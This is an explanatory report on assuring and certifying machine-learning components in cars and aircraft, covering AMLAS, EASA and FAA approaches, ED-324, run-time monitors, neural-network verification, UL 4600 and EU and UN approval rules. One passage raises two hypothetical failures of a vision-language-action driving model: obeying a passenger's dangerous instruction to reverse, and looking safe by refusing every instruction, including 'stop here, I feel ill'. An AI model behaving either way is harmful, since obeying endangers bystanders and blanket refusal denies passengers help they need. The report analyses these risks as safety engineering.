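In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles. This type of document needs less agreement than a full standard. It builds on ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers functions that work as designed but are not good enough. ISO 21448 matters more for learned components, since a detector that overlooks a construction worker has not malfunctioned. ISO/PAS 8800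 requires an argument that the AI part is safe, and covers data and monitoring after release. It leaves the numerical targets to the manufacturer, so it would not have settled where SMIRK's 93 percent should come from. It helps carmakers in practice because they can use the result in the reviews and signed release they already carry out under ISO 26262.

York's own researchers recognise that AMLAS covers too little by itself. Paterson and colleagues recommend combining it with ISO 21448 or with SACE, York's later guidance for whole autonomous systems in complex environments. For SMIRK, the wider analysis would have to support the assumptions in the component's assurance case, above all that a driver will brake when the system doesn't.

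AMLAS is harder to apply to reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and receives a numerical reward for good results, so there may be no labelled examples to check. AMLAS users have applied the method to one such program, the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. The first two stages were the most difficult, because clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to agree on what counted as unsafe treatment for a condition in which doctors themselves are often uncertain. A York variant called AMLAS-RL adapts the stages to reinforcement learning. The data stage has to cover the reward and the environment in which the program practises, because a carelessly designed reward can teach dangerous behaviour even if no labels are wrong.

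### When the model comes from somebody else

SMIRK's developers could account for every picture used to train their detector. This is becoming unusual, because many developers now start from a model that another organisation trained on a vast collection of pictures and text, then adjust it with a smaller collection of their own.

AMLAS allows developers, in principle, to reuse models trained for another task. In its stop-sign example, the developers start with a network from a self-driving truck and record in the log why they expect the two tasks to be similar. But AMLAS states that it is mainly concerned with traditional components, not generative models. The truck's network was trained on road data, whereas a general model may have been trained on holiday photographs, advertisements and video games that the person who signs for the car did not choose.

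A vision-language-action model is the most demanding case. It takes in camera images and written or spoken instructions, and produces driving commands and a commentary. SimLingo, a research system of this kind, is built on another group's general vision-language model. A car driven by such a model might obey a passenger's instruction to reverse without checking whether anyone is behind it.

Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, propose two argument patterns for this danger. One is used to argue that the car rejects dangerous instructions, and the other that it accepts safe ones. Both divide the claim by what the car is doing, such as crossing an intersection, changing lanes, overtaking or reversing. Before using them, engineers do an ordinary hazard analysis and extend it with "safe events", which record what should happen when the car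 follows a harmless instruction. Whoever writes the safety case then fills in the patterns and looks for evidence for each of the smallest claims.

The patterns are useful because without them a system could easily look safe by refusing every instruction. A car that ignores "stop here, I feel ill" is also dangerous. Yu and colleagues give a less persuasive reason for the second pattern. They say SimLingo must follow safe instructions to avoid too many penalty points in its simulator, but a benchmark's scoring rules are a poor basis for a safety goal.

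Splitting the claim by manoeuvre also doesn't address the largest source of variation, which is how people word their instructions. The SimLingo analysis covers nine manoeuvres, but there are unlimited ways to ask for each. "Reverse" may be easy to refuse when a child stands behind the car, while "go back a bit, I dropped my phone" may not be. The case for SimLingo applies to a camera-only system in CARLA, a driving simulator where cars and pedestrians move at random. Real people don't move at random, and some step into the road because they expect the car to stop. Both patterns also concern only instructions. A car could handle every instruction correctly and still fail to recognise a person in a wheelchair because of a gap in training pictures that the carmaker has never seen.

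Lee and colleagues describe a more general mismatch between traditional safety cases and large models. These safety cases depend on a stable design with known ways of failing, but developers discover much of what a large model can do only after training it. The supplier may also change the model without the buyer's agreement, so the buyer cannot be sure that the safety case covers the version in use. A carmaker can largely avoid this problem by storing a fixed copy of the weights in the vehicle. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, the carmaker has to rely on the supplier to say which version is running.

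### What a supplier would have to attest

Suppose that Alder Motors buys a vision-language model from Rowan Models, an invented company, and adjusts it to drive the Alder 3. Rowan cannot attest that the model is safe for driving, because it knows nothing about the car's brakes, cameras or roads. It can attest to facts about the model that Alder has no other way to learn:

| Part | What Rowan Models could attest | What Alder Motors must still do |
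|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Rowan; signatory: its head of training data, by name | Confirm that this person has access to the training records |
| Object | The exact weights, identified by a checksum, and the software that prepares pictures and text | Check that the car runs these files, and attest separately to its own adjusted version |
| Requirement | The training data came from the listed sources, up to a stated date, and excluded the listed test sets | Set targets for pedestrians and instructions on its own roads |
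| Evidence | An inventory of sources, records of what Rowan filtered out, results for known weaknesses | Have an independent assessor inspect samples, and run its own tests |
| Conditions and assumptions | Stated picture sizes and languages; no further training or compression | Keep to these conditions or repeat the tests |
| Consequence if false | Rowan tells Alder within a fixed time, keeps the old version available and pays an agreed share of the cost of repair | Withdraw its own attestation and deal with the cars already sold |

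A checksum is a short code calculated from a file. If the checksum is well designed, even a tiny change to a model's weights produces a different code, so two people can confirm that they are referring to the same model without comparing millions of numbers.

Stage 5 of AMLAS depends on the exclusion of test sets. Infotiv knew that SMIRK's detector had not been trained on the verification pictures. The training data of a model that has learned from much of the public internet may include any well-known collection of street scenes, so a good score on such a collection might partly reflect memory. Alder can restore the test's independence without trusting Rowan by using pictures that it takes after Rowan has frozen the weights. The test would still reveal nothing about rare situations that Alder's photographers also failed to encounter.

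Rowan may refuse to disclose its sources, for commercial reasons or because it has no complete record of them. Alder could then complete the data stage only for the pictures it added itself. It would have to state that it does not know what the original model was trained on, and rely more on its own tests and a separate run-time monitor. The companies behind SMIRK would not put their names to a demonstrator even though they could list every picture in its data, so a model supplier will probably offer a narrower statement than the one in the table. A buyer should compare the supplier's statement with the table line by line, because each missing line becomes an assumption in the carmaker's own attestation.

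## Aviation's standards for learned components, 2020 to 2026

SMIRK's engineers were free to choose York's method, but a company that supplies aircraft equipment needs the regulator to accept its method before the regulator will accept its results. By December 2026, neither EASA nor the FAA had settled on a general method for learned components. Europe had a proposed regulation and a draft standard, while the United States had a roadmap and an agreement about one small network.

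### EASA's learning assurance

EASA began by working with Daedalean, a Swiss startup developing a camera system to guide aircraft to a runway. Their 2020 joint study produced the first proposed guidelines for machine learning in aircraft and defined "learning assurance", according to Aviation Week's *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft*. The term covers all the planned work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. Aviation Today (2021) quoted EASA as saying that checks should move to the data and the training, and that the hardest part is guaranteeing that performance on a sample carries over to data the aircraft receives later.

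EASA developed the idea in concept papers, which show applicants what it is likely to expect. The first, in December 2021, covered systems that assist a person (Level 1). The second, in March 2024, added systems that act under a person's supervision (Level 2). In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a draft of the third, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and automation that may run with nobody present (Level 3). These levels describe how much the system decides and are separate from the development assurance levels, A to E, which reflect how much harm a failure could do. A Level 1 system can therefore still need strict assurance if its bad advice could cause a crash.

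EASA's concept papers are not binding. The second is 283 pages long and lists its author, its reviewer and its approver, who is EASA's chief engineer. But in it EASA accepts no liability for its accuracy and doesn't promise approval to applicants who follow it.

One of EASA's objectives is to set a measurable limit on how much worse a component will perform in use than on known data. Such a limit can be calculated from a test on n fresh, independent examples. With 95 percent confidence, the true error rate is at most the measured rate plus √(3/(2n)), which is 1.2 percentage points for 10,000 examples. A limit can also be calculated from the training data alone, by allowing for every network that training might have produced. A detector of SMIRK's size has 7.5 million weights, so at 32 bits each there are 2^240,000,000 possible networks. With a million training pictures, the simplest bound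 of this type puts the true error rate at most 912 percentage points above the training error, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 100 percent. Sharper bounds exist, but fresh test data is usually more useful evidence, though it supports claims only about conditions like those in the test.

EASA commissioned a two-year research project called MLEAP to find workable methods. A consortium of Airbus Protect, the French measurement laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis studied whether data represent the conditions of use, whether performance carries over to new data, and how robust the models are. The whole approach depends on these questions, but the results were modest. The project identified "some methods and tools", according to EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

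On 10 November 2025 EASA published its first proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, in response to the European Union's AI Act. They cover assurance, human factors and ethics for Level 1 and Level 2 systems. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* lists the FAA, Boeing, Thales and Amazon among the members of the group that helped write them. The public comment period closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that EASA had not yet responded to the comments, and that a second proposal would apply the general framework to each area of aviation. Applicants therefore have no final European rule to comply with, and EASA meanwhile handles individual projects through special conditions based on the concept papers.

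### The W-shaped process

Aviation engineers usually draw development as a V. The left arm runs down from the requirements for the aircraft to the code, and the right arm runs up through tests of larger and larger parts. EASA adds a second V for learned components, which makes a W. The table follows the steps in EASA's concept papers, using a hypothetical camera that finds the runway as an example.

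| Step | Evidence | For the runway camera |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Targets and the operational design domain | Finds the centreline to within 3 m, by day, in visibility above 5 km |
| Data management | Data requirements, separate data sets, checks on labels and gaps | Approaches to 200 runways, with 40 kept for testing |
| Training | The model, with a record of its data, tools and settings | Weights file 12 |
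| Verification of the learning | Performance and robustness on unfamiliar data | Errors on the 40 runways, with and without glare |
| Implementation | A record of every conversion for the aircraft's computer | Weights rounded from 32 bits to 8 |
| Verification of the converted model | Tests on the aircraft's hardware | The same pictures give the same answers to within 0.2 m |
| Verification of the data and learning | A check on the earlier data work | One airport turns up in both training and test data under two names |
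| Verification of the requirements | Tests of the component in its system | Flights with the real camera |

The first four rows make up the first V, which ends with a trained model that works on the developers' machines. The second V is needed because the aircraft runs a different model. Its computer is much smaller than the ones used for training, so engineers convert the model to fit. If they store weights between −1 and 1 in 8 bits, a weight of 0.4137 becomes 0.4157. One such change is harmless, but the conversion makes millions of them.

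Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025) point out in *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that engineers have to test the converted model's fidelity after integration, because checking the software and hardware items separately can't confirm it. A chip supplier and a software company could each deliver an item that meets its own standard, yet neither could confirm that the runway camera still behaves as it did in training.

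The W-shaped process does not restore the lost trail from requirement to code. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog post about the draft third concept paper, EASA treats the declared operating conditions as a "proxy" for that trail. If investigators of a bad landing established that the camera was working within its declared conditions, they could determine who was accountable for the error but not what caused it.

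### ED-324 / ARP6983

The joint committee that published the 2021 statement of concerns has since been writing a standard meant to resolve them. EUROCAE calls it ED-324 and SAE International calls it ARP6983. It fits between the existing standards for aircraft systems and those for software and hardware, including DO-178C, and leaves them unchanged. Regulators are expected to accept it as a means of compliance, as they accept DO-178C for ordinary software.

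Assurance applies to a "machine learning constituent". SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, defines this as a bounded set of one or more models and the data processing needed to run them, "considered as a single entity for assurance purposes". For the runway camera, the constituent would include the code that crops each picture and corrects its brightness. This boundary is sensible because the same weights can produce different outputs if the cropping changes. A constituent can contain several pieces of software and hardware or be part of a single piece.

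The first issue covers only components trained by supervised learning before they enter service. Developers must first do the usual hazard assessment, and they can't use the standard if the result is above development assurance level C. At level C or below, the severity of a failure determines which objectives they must meet and which records they must keep. The standard doesn't cover information security or human factors. It is also narrower than the rules it should support, because NPA 2025-07 includes unsupervised learning, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025).

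The committee's presentation describes a deployed model as software that is either correct or incorrect, but it also defines safety in machine learning as performance at set thresholds, with some acceptance of error. These two statements are hard to reconcile. If the limit is five missed runways in a thousand, a camera that misses three is "correct" despite those errors. "Correct" can then only mean that the error rate is below a limit somebody has accepted, so an attestation under the standard should name that person.

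The committee originally aimed to publish ED-324 in 2022. SAE's first ballot closed in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE held a public consultation that August and September, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026 but missed that date too. EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, the working group's page, lists ED-324 as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026 and the group's next meeting as 7 December, so the standard was still unpublished on 5 December. The official worked examples, once planned for the second quarter of 2026, are now due in June 2027, so the first applicants will have the standard's objectives but no official examples of how to meet them.

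EASA has worried that the standard will come too late for the agency's rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA also set conditions for recognising the standard, including that it continue to cover air traffic control as well as aircraft.

### Why the cap is at level C

The limit on the assurance level is a judgement about how far a signature can be relied on. Aviation regulators usually set the following limits for failures of a system on a large aircraft. The last column applies the formula for failure-free testing at 95 percent confidence.

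| Level | Worst effect | Most failures allowed | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 flight hours | 300,000 |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 3 billion |

A hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would collect the hours for level C in one year but would need a century for level B. Nobody tests ordinary software for that long either, but the people who sign for it rely on traceable requirements, code review and coverage. That evidence is weaker for a learned component, so someone who signed at level B would depend mostly on tests that take too long to run.

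That is the best argument for the cap, and the regulators have reached the same position. EASA will at first refuse learned components at levels A and B, and the committee, which includes regulators, has not agreed on guidance for them. The committee's presentation describes the cap as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology.

One argument against the cap is that it depends on the harm a failure could do and ignores how hard the component is to check. A network with 300 neurons and five numerical inputs gets the same limit as a vision model with millions of weights, although engineers can prove a good deal about the small one. Another is that the cap ignores accidents the component would prevent. According to mefby's post, EASA's draft third paper would partly address this by allowing a system that demonstrably makes flying safer overall to have its required level lowered by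 one, within limits and with the consent of an EASA board. If ED-324 recognised such a reduction, some level B functions would fall within the cap. Their safety benefits would help justify the risk, but the reduction would not add any evidence about how they fail.

The cap also relies on an honest hazard assessment. Boeing's engineers rated a failure of MCAS in normal flight as "major", and a learned function with that rating would fall within the cap. A company whose component is rated level B will have a strong incentive to revisit the assessment. The cap seems right for vision systems at present. It is much harder to defend for small networks with well-defined inputs, and a later issue could treat them separately.

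### The FAA starts from applications

The FAA began this work later than EASA, in about 2022, and published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. The agency prefers to learn from individual projects before it writes general rules. Applicants use the existing safety process wherever it works and settle the rest with the FAA in an "issue paper", which records an agreed way to show compliance. The roadmap favours starting with low-risk uses and separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. Initial approvals will cover only learned AI.

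The FAA also warns against treating AI as a person, and wants designers and developers to remain accountable. EASA is less definite about the most automated systems. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) lists "who remains responsible for the decision" as a question those regulators might ask applicants. It adds that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, because people can trust a system too much or too little.

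The regulators disagree more seriously about evidence. The FAA is concerned that ED-324 puts too much emphasis on how developers work and too little on the model they produce. It wants requirements on the deployed model's properties and evidence that the model meets them. These properties include precision, expected error and the confidence in that figure, sensitivity to small changes in input, and behaviour inside and outside the model's operating conditions. The applicant must also show that the data cover the whole range of valid inputs.

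The FAA has a point, since a careful team can follow every step and still train a bad network. But for decades it has accepted DO-178C or its earlier editions, which are largely about process. Measuring the runway camera's performance can't show how it handles a kind of runway missing from the test data, but a review of how the team chose the runways might expose the gap. An applicant needs both kinds of evidence, and for now may have to organize them differently for each regulator. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, warn that the cost of doing everything twice could keep machine learning out of aircraft altogether. Their employers would bear that cost, which gives them an interest in the matter, but the duplication is real. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*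 (2026), the final report of a three-year American project, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

### Run-time monitors

Engineers can avoid some of these problems by making the critical claim about a part they already know how to assure. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, a complex controller runs the machine while a simple monitor watches it. If the machine nears a state from which it could not recover, the monitor hands control to a simple backup. ASTM International applied the idea to unmanned aircraft in its standard F3269, first published in 2017.

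Suppose that a neural network steers a drone that must never cross the boundary of an airfield. The monitor compares the distance to the boundary with the distance the drone needs to stop:

d = vτ + v²/2a

Here v is the speed, τ the delay before the backup acts and a the deceleration. At 20 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, the drone needs 10 + 50 = 60 metres to stop. If its measured position can be wrong by 5 metres, the monitor must switch to the backup while the drone is still at least 65 metres from the boundary. As long as these figures hold, the drone stays inside the boundary, whatever the network commands. Engineers can develop the monitor, the switch and the backup under DO-178C, and retraining the network does not affect the argument.

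The method depends on having a safe backup action. A drone can stop and hover, but an airliner about to land has to climb away from the runway, which carries its own risks. EASA doesn't lower the assurance level of a learned component just because it is part of a larger system, so the designer has to show that the monitor catches the component's failures.

Monitors are much less effective against perception errors. The drone's monitor gets its position from satellite navigation and doesn't rely on the network to locate the boundary. For the runway camera, the dangerous failure is reporting the wrong position with high confidence. If the aircraft then flies a smooth approach to a point beside the runway, its speed, angle and rate of descent will all look normal to a monitor.

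The monitor could compare the camera with satellite navigation. If a working camera is accurate to 3 metres and the satellite position to 10, the two can differ by up to 13 metres when nothing is wrong, so the monitor has to tolerate that much. But if the satellite position is off by 10 metres in the same direction as the camera's error, the camera can be wrong by 23 metres without an alarm. An error that large is enough to put the aircraft over the edge of a runway 45 metres wide.

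Checking whether the camera has missed a truck on the runway is harder still, because satellite navigation gives no information about trucks. The monitor would need another sensor that can find them, such as radar. If that sensor caught everything the camera misses, the safety claim would no longer depend on the camera. In practice, the second sensor catches only some of the misses, and the attestation has to specify which. A learned check for unfamiliar images, like SMIRK's, doesn't solve this, because the check needs the same kind of assurance as the detector.

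### Formal verification since ACAS Xu

Unlike tests, which sample a component's behaviour, a mathematical proof can cover every input within a range. The standard example is a research version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers wanted to replace a lookup table of about two gigabytes with 45 small neural networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers and about 13,000 weights. Each network takes in the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

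In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of these networks, including that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and flying towards it. Such proofs are difficult because each neuron has two states. It outputs its total if that is positive and zero otherwise, so 300 neurons have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of states. A verification program avoids trying them all by working out which combinations are possible. For example, if a neuron computes 2a − b, where a is between 0.1 and 0.2 and b is between 0.5 and 0.9, the total is always between −0.7 and −0.1. The neuron therefore outputs zero for all these inputs, and the program can ignore its other state. If the total could be either positive or negative, the program splits the problem into two cases, one for each state.

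*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still includes ACAS Xu as a benchmark. Four properties apply to all 45 ACAS Xu networks and six apply to one network each, for a total of 186 verification problems. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Leading tools now solve most of the problems in seconds or minutes.

Larger networks are harder to verify. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-complete, so the work can grow explosively with the size of the network, and puts the limit at a few thousand neurons. The paper promotes a rival statistical method, and the limit it gives fits the 2017 technique better than current ones. Later tools have proved properties of image networks with millions of weights, but most of those proofs show only that one particular image keeps its label under a small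 disturbance. Another benchmark in the 2026 competition comes closer to real changes in conditions. It requires a proof that a classifier of handwritten digits is right on every variation of an image that a second, generative network can produce within a given range. Such a proof covers real changes only to the extent that the generative network reproduces them.

Some recent work replaces the yes-or-no answer with a probability. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) divides the possible inputs into regions that are certainly safe, certainly unsafe or undecided. If the unsafe regions hold 1 percent of the probability and the undecided ones 2 percent, the chance of an unsafe output is between 1 and 3 percent. On ACAS Xu, the method mostly gave tighter limits than an earlier tool called ProbStar, while another competing tool did not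 finish any problem within the time limit. A safety assessor can use such a figure more easily than a failed proof, but the figure depends on an estimate of how often each situation occurs.

ACAS Xu is unusually well suited to proof. Its inputs are physical quantities, so an engineer can define "straight ahead" as a range of angles, whereas nobody can define "a runway in haze" as a range of pixel values. The old table also provides a correct answer for every case. However, the ten properties leave most of the networks' advice unexamined, and rounding the weights for a smaller computer produces a new network that needs new proofs. Whoever signed for an ACAS Xu network could vouch for the proved properties almost without reservation, provided that the aircraft's sensors report the right distance, angles and speeds.

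### The first approvals and their signatories

Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals of learned functions by the end of 2025. EASA's September 2026 summary of its AI work lists concept papers, research and proposed rules, but no approved product.

In the clearest public case, Collins Aerospace developed a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing an algorithm that needs more computing power. The company chose a function at level D, where a failure has only minor effects and the pilot makes the decision. Collins gave the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) a description of the network and its operating conditions, an account of its data and training, and test results. They agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules, and the FAA approved an issue paper that applies to several of its minimum standards for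 aircraft equipment.

Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude that novel algorithms "can be certified under existing processes". That goes a little too far, since an issue paper establishes how a company may show compliance but does not approve a finished product. The hardest questions also don't arise at level D, where DO-178C requires neither detailed low-level requirements nor code coverage. A neural network can't supply either in the usual form, so the first level C project will have to find substitutes for both.

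Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, give the issue paper's project number, SP06883WI-Q, but do not name anyone who signed it. For equipment under these minimum standards, the manufacturer certifies that its product conforms, and the FAA issues an authorisation on that basis. Collins would therefore make the first attestation for the network. Whoever later installs the equipment in an aircraft needs separate approval, and the FAA or one of its designees would have to find that the altitude adviser works properly in that aircraft.

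## Approval of self-driving vehicles on the basis of a safety case, 2020 to 2026

Aviation regulators are keeping learned components out of functions whose failure could cause a fatal accident. Road regulators had less choice, because driverless taxis that rely on learned perception were already carrying passengers. Between 2020 and 2026, these regulators gave the safety case a legal role in approving vehicles, first in the European Union and then in rules agreed at the United Nations. The manufacturer writes the case, and most disputes are about who checks it, who signs it and who may read it.

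### UL 4600: criteria for judging a safety case

Underwriters Laboratories, an American non-profit standards body, published UL 4600 in April 2020 for vehicles that drive without a human. The standard covers how to build the safety case, risk analysis, testing, the quality of tools and data, and how the vehicle deals with people who aren't driving it. It also goes well beyond the driving software, and the topics listed in Edge Case Research's *ANSI/UL 4600 Basics* (2020) include maintenance, data networks, cloud computing, emergency responders and what happens when the vehicle leaves its operational design domain.

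UL 4600 mostly leaves the choice of method to the developer. According to ANSI, the American standards institute, a developer must keep a hazard log but may use any reasonable approach to compile it. For many topics the standard has "prompt elements", lists of things the safety case's author has to consider. The requirements are necessary but possibly not sufficient, and designers are expected to add their own items, according to the scope clause reproduced in UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*. Such lists help prevent simple forgetting, and one that mentioned road workers might have helped SMIRK's engineers.

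The standard sets no acceptable level of risk and no pass mark. Conformance therefore means only that a case is reasonably complete and well formed. Someone still has to decide whether the risk it describes is tolerable.

A developer establishes conformance with UL 4600 through a self-audit and an independent assessment. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* reports that the independent assessor may be an employee of the company, as under ISO 26262. The second edition, published in March 2022, revised the provisions on independent and external assessment, according to Underwriters Laboratories' *Second Edition of UL 4600 Published*. Readers of a conformance statement still need to know whether the assessor was an employee of the company.

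The most useful idea in UL 4600 is probably the safety performance indicator, a measurement that a company keeps taking after release. According to Edge Case Research, indicators should show whether the system behaves safely, whether the assumptions in the safety case are true and whether field data look as expected. Suppose Alder Motors builds a driverless shuttle whose safety case assumes that a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle at most once in 10,000 kilometres. In the first 30,000 kilometres, the shuttles record nine such events. At the assumed rate, the company should expect three, and the chance of nine or more is about 0.4 percent. The assumption is almost certainly wrong, so the engineers have to revisit every claim that depends on it, even if the shuttles avoided all nine people and the crash figures showed no problem.

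### A published safety case, and who accepts it

Uber's self-driving division published its "Safety Case Framework" in July 2019 and let anyone reuse it, as Mobility Engineering Technology reports. One of the division's test cars had killed a pedestrian in Arizona the year before. The framework's top goal is that the vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. This goal has five subgoals: the vehicle drives proficiently, fails safely, keeps improving, withstands misuse and unavoidable events, and comes from a trustworthy company. Aurora, which later bought the division, uses the same five headings for its driverless trucks.

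Uber published the goals without the evidence, like a Goal Structuring Notation diagram with no evidence nodes. An outsider could use the framework to see which arguments the company intended to make and to notice missing ones, but could not check any test results.

Developers also made the final decision to accept their own safety cases. Aurora announced in 2025 that it had completed the case for its first driverless route, and its own leadership made the decision to accept it. Waymo likewise decides for itself whether a new release is safe enough. No US federal authority has to accept a developer's safety case, whereas an oil company must persuade the Health and Safety Executive before it can operate a platform in the North Sea.

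### What Cruise left out

Outside checks also depend on what the company tells the regulator. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as an impact from the side, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

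Cruise staff met officials the next day and played a video of the crash in several of the meetings. They did not point out the dragging, and poor internet connections sometimes interrupted the video. The company's written report to NHTSA also omitted the dragging. Cruise later hired a law firm, which blamed poor leadership and mistakes in judgement but found that the evidence did not establish a deliberate attempt to mislead.

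The omission probably harmed Cruise more than a full report would have. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In 2024 the company agreed to pay NHTSA a civil penalty of $1.5 million. It also admitted to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and paid a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business that December, though its cost and growing competition also contributed.

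A report can mislead even if every sentence in it is accurate. Another driver largely caused the first impact, but the dragging resulted from a decision by Cruise's software, which was what a regulator most needed to know. The law therefore has to prohibit false statements in safety reports and also require the facts that would change the reader's conclusion, as British law now does.

### Who attests what under the EU regulation

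The European Union has required a documented safety argument for driverless vehicles since September 2022. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers type approval of the driving system in vehicles that serve a predefined area, run between two fixed hubs or park themselves. The central document, called a "safety concept", must contain an argument and the results that support it.

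Alder Motors needs a certificate for its safety management system before it can get approval for the shuttle. The approval authority or its technical service, a testing organisation that works for it, audits how Alder handles design, testing, release, incidents and repairs. Alder must have independent internal audits at intervals, for instance every two years, and must make sure that its suppliers have similar systems. The certificate lasts at most three years. The authority can check again at any time, and must withdraw the certificate if it finds major failings that Alder does not immediately address. If Alder loses the certificate, it can also lose the vehicle's approval.

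The regulation includes templates for most of the statements that follow:

| Who | Document | What it states |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Declaration in the application | The driving system is free of unreasonable safety risks to occupants and other road users |
| Manufacturer, with the signatory's name and function | Declaration on safety management | The necessary processes are installed and will be maintained |
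| Technical service | Signed and dated assessment report | It carried out the assessment and reported the results in accordance with the regulation; its final judgement |
| Authority | Signed safety management certificate | The manufacturer complies with the regulation, until a stated date |
| Authority | Type-approval certificate, with the assessment results attached | The driving system of this vehicle type meets the technical requirements |

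Only the manufacturer explicitly affirms that the system is free of unreasonable risk. The template for that statement has no space for a person's name, while the declaration about processes requires one. Somebody at Alder would therefore sign personally for the company's procedures, but the company as a whole would make the more important claim that the shuttle is free of unreasonable risk.

The regulation defines an unreasonable risk as an overall risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The manufacturer sets the acceptance criteria, considering accident data, the performance of careful drivers and the state of the art. It has to show that the risk does not increase overall or in any safety-relevant scenario. The requirement for individual scenarios is much harder to demonstrate. For example, even Waymo's cars have had too few head-on crashes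 to show whether the risk of such crashes has increased.

The authority must assess whether the documents show all this, which it does by spot checks. It establishes that the argument is "understandable and logical" and that the vehicle implements it, and checks that the validation plans are robust and complete. This is a reasonable use of a few experts' time, but a weaker check than many people would imagine an official approval involves. An approval certificate would be more informative if it listed the parts of the argument the authority had examined.

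The regulation requires assessors to be competent in ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 and able to relate them to cybersecurity, but its clause on competence does not mention machine learning. An assessor could therefore meet the requirement without being able to judge whether the shuttle's training data were adequate, although ISO 21448 does address objects that a working detector misses.

### What the authority's own tests can confirm

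The authority then tests the vehicle or watches the technical service do so. It chooses the speeds, positions and other details itself, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to tune the vehicle to a known test. The tests cover a pedestrian dummy crossing at 5 km/h, a cyclist at 15 km/h, a fallen scooter and a car in front that brakes hard, where the shuttle's operating conditions include them. The shuttle must also not brake harder than 5 m/s² for something it can safely roll over, such as a manhole cover or a small branch.

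Computer simulation can supplement these tests but can't replace them. If Alder uses a simulator for situations too dangerous to stage, it has to show that the results agree with physical tests of the same kind. The Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's scientific service, has published guidance on the authority's tests so that authorities in different countries apply the rules the same way.

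The tests are too few to establish a low failure rate. If the shuttle passes all 40 tests, the formula for failure-free testing supports a claim that it fails at most 7 percent of the time, and only if the authority draws the tests at random from real traffic. The tests are more valuable as a check on the documents. The regulation requires the results to match the manufacturer's description, so if the shuttle brakes later than predicted in its safety concept, the authority has reason to distrust the thousands of simulated results it cannot repeat.

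The EU began to widen the scheme in March 2026, when the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules. Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) reports that the amendment removed the limits on how many vehicles with automated valet parking an authority can approve.

### Two UN texts with different legal effects

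On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules, known as WP.29, adopted the first worldwide rules for driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The technical content is largely shared, but there are two documents, because countries belong to two different treaties. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains the difference:

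| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement; applied in the EU, Japan, South Korea and elsewhere | 1998 Agreement; includes the United States, China and Canada |
| Who reviews the safety case | Type-approval authority | An assessor, depending on the country |
| Legal effect | Countries that apply it recognise one another's approvals | A template that each country may turn into its own rules |
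| Date of effect | End of January 2027, if too few countries object | Established by the vote in June 2026; binding only where a country adopts it |

The January date comes from a treaty notice of 30 July, in which the United Nations (2026) gave governments six months to object. The regulation fails if more than a fifth of the parties object. Otherwise, it enters into force on the day it is adopted under the treaty. No manufacturer could therefore hold an approval under Regulation No. 185 yet in early December 2026. For the global technical regulation, NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start a domestic process after the vote and to give written notice if it cannot adopt the rules.

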